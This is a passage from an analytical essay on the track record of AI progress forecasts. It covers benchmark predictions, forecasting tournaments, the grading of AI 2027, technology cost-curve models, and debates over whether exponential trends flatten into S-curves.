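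Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have hurt the MMLU forecast but does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning, which he later reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023). For the MATH benchmark, he considered overall trends and also listed possible causes of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. He could easily imagine these causes adding 14 points, for a score of about 64%. The actual score was 69.6%, slightly below the median of his full forecast but above the estimate based on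 the list alone. He had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

Steinhardt's MMLU forecast was also reasonable, with the result at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had said beforehand looked too low, because combining two existing systems would give about 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. He ranked his own forecasts about level with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and well ahead of Hypermind's, but that ranking is based on only two questions.

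### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to AI outcomes that later occurred.

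| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' estimate for Olympiad gold was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The four outcomes favour the experts over the superforecasters, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that would apply if they were independent, because all four depended on the progress of language models. Across all 38 questions that had answers by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

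The superforecasters' errors came partly from out-of-date information. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to their having missed the best score's recent jump to 50%.

In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

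The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts. The panel forecast that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14%. A model has scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, so the comparison is rough.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey about the end of 2025. Most of its 421 participants came through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 where these had raised them.

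| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
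| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

A few dozen participants explained their answers. On Cybench, many gave little attention to the existing trend and reasoned that the problems were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. On SWE-bench Verified, some predicted scores near 90%, arguing that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests that flaws in the benchmark partly explain why scores fell short of those forecasts. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved every task correctly would score only about 84%.

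Extrapolation also failed for revenue. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the corrected $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in forecasting benchmark results. A year of these results is not enough to tell which group is right about the longer term, because someone can expect high benchmark scores and still doubt that they mean much for the economy.

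In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted the longest time horizon that models would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. By early March the forecast already looked clearly too low, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have overestimated AI progress, at least so far. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Its main method was to extend trends in compute and time horizons, then apply judgement and a model of how AI would speed up its own development.

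AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own predictions for 2025, from its AI 2027 scenario, with what happened. The group calculated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means that progress kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. The average over categories was about 65%, which the group later put at about 75%. In the scenario, a rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 75% it would begin after 28 months. The group expected the whole takeoff to happen later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because growth in compute and staff would probably slow.

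The results behind this average varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected version of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

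The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got the lowest grade. Much of the shortfall arose because the group had lowered its starting estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the forecasters, gives the same explanation.

Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but the group averaged the categories instead because seven of the predictions were about compute. That reason is sensible, though the group chose the method while grading itself. An independent grader might reasonably have given a score anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

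Some public predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. A third offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would build an AI able to prove theorems as well as he could by the end of 2025. None of these things happened, so always raising one's forecast would not have worked either.

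### Judgement against simple formulas

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also compared its participants with two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change program, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

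The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple programs. The comparison also covers every subject in the tournament, so it does not show that extrapolation would have won on the AI questions alone. In Steinhardt's contest, a no-change forecast of 6.9% for MATH would have been even less accurate than the forecasters' 12.7%.

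Technology costs provide a much longer record. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six cost-forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data before some past year, forecasting the following years and measuring the error.

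Two of the formulas did best. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time, and Wright's law has cost falling as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The two gave nearly equal accuracy, with Wright's law slightly ahead. The reason is that production usually grew exponentially as well:

cost ∝ e^(−mt) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−m/g)

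The same ambiguity arises in AI, because a scaling law and a trend over calendar time can fit the data equally well when training compute grows at a steady rate.

A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so choosing a better formula helped less than knowing how predictable a technology was.

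Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The team predicted that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction. It predicted 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a simple model. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and looks τ years ahead, then, with independent yearly shocks,

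squared error ∝ τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from errors in the estimated drift. With six years of data, about what METR had for its first trend, the typical logarithmic error is 2.8 times as large at five years as at one. If forecasts were typically off by a factor of two after one year, they would be off by a factor of about seven after five. Anyone who doubles the forecast length should therefore widen the range considerably, even if the trend has been perfectly smooth so far.

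According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that projections from past cost curves had beaten experts' direct estimates of energy costs. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. Those for hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic, perhaps because those industries were too small to have much of a cost record.

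For technologies without a long record, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex each part of a technology was and how much it had to be customised for each site, which they could judge more reliably than future costs. The researchers then took the likely rate of cost decline from technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method uses a first-principles judgement about a technology's structure to choose which past trend to apply.

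Researchers have no comparable database of first-principles claims about AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases. In their proposal, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected ten people to make significant advances in one summer, which was far too optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would soon stall, and he was largely right. The paper concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement. Five cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often such arguments succeed, but Dreyfus's case shows that a correct argument about existing methods can reveal little about later ones.

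### A faster trend and tests that filled up

Extrapolation also goes wrong when a trend changes speed. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, and to three other measures. It judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of later models that were not in the data used to fit it.

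Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. On these three measures, the most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The acceleration on the other measures may be specific to mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers during training.

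Since then the index has risen steadily. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Extending that rate from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The older rate would have given about 159. Epoch AI calculated the faster rate from data up to December 2025, so only the rise after that date counts as an out-of-sample success.

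Scores on individual benchmarks have been much less steady. When Epoch AI added a tier of especially hard problems to FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the organisers' standard conditions.

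Such jumps are compatible with a steady rise in ability. On many tests, the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow exponentially as ability rises. A rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months means the odds roughly quadrupled every three months. At that rate, the score would have been about 1% three months before the tier appeared. A forecaster who drew a straight line through 1% and 5% would have predicted about 23% for September 2026. One who extrapolated the growth in the odds would have come much closer, but a low score based on two or three solved problems is too noisy to show how fast the odds are growing.

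### Whether every exponential flattens

Critics of trend extrapolation often point out that exponential growth always ends, usually by leveling off into an S-curve. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves* argue that a forecaster who knows growth will level off should include that in the model and roughly estimate the curve's midpoint and maximum.

Early data on an S-curve contain almost no information about its maximum. A standard S-curve falls below a pure exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the maximum already reached, so it is 5% below at 5% of the maximum and 50% below at half the maximum. The top of METR's range for a single model's horizon is often several times the bottom, so a bend might not be visible on its chart until the horizon was at least halfway to its maximum. Adding a bend in the wrong place can also make short-term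 forecasts worse.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. It put the curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its maximum at the midpoint, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 length, or under four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint. The model's 12-hour horizon exceeds that limit even after the largest correction METR considered.

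The choice of error measure contributed to the mistake. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, but Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. In their method, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as one on a four-minute horizon, so a few recent models largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested the fit only on the data used to make it.

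Ge and colleagues wanted to show that other curves fit the same data. They said that they did not intend a rigorous forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their second model gives a better reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a system's ability as the product of its base model and its reasoning training, each following its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the total growing for a while, so a series of separate technologies can look like a single exponential. Growth continues only if researchers keep finding new technologies. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The Epoch index shows no slowdown up to September, but a gradual one might not be visible yet.

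Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives other examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, and it kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they continued to fall. But the airspeed record did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, after several generations of engines. An engineer could have calculated the limit of the last kind of engine, and an economist could have guessed that nobody would pay to develop a faster one.

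The essay argues that anyone who predicts a bend should offer a model of this kind. Without one, it recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is T years old,

chance of lasting at least s more years = T / (T + s)

Astral Codex Ten dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. That age gives it a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years, a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years, and a 25% chance of lasting at least 21 more.

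The answer depends on when the trend began. Measured from the acceleration of 2024, the trend was about two years old, so under the rule it had a 50% chance of ending within two more years. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people argue most about a trend when it has become large enough to strain budgets or electricity supplies. Forecasters know something about those limits, while the rule is meant for cases of complete ignorance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* mentions Steinhardt's comparison of METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, which records carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists can forecast that curve partly because they know where the carbon dioxide comes from and can measure emissions separately.

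Lindy's law also doesn't indicate whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes. In early 2024, the rule would have given the five-year-old trend about a 29% chance of ending within two years. The trend did change that year, when it sped up.
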